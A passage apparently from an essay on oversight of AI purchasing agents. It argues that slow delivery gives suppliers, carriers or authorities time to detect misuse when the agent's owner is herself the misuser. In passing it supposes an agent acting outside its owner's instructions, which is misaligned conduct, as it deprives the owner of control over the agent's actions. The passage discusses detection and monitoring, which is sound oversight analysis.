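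The most serious objection is that delay achieves nothing if nobody is looking, because when q is zero the chance of detection is zero however long the parcel takes. When an agent acts outside its instructions, its owner is best placed to notice, because she knows what she asked for. If she is misusing the agent herself, her alerts and approvals are no safeguard, and the supplier, the carrier or the authorities have to notice instead. A three-week delivery gives them a better chance of doing so if another supplier has already reported refusing the same buyer.
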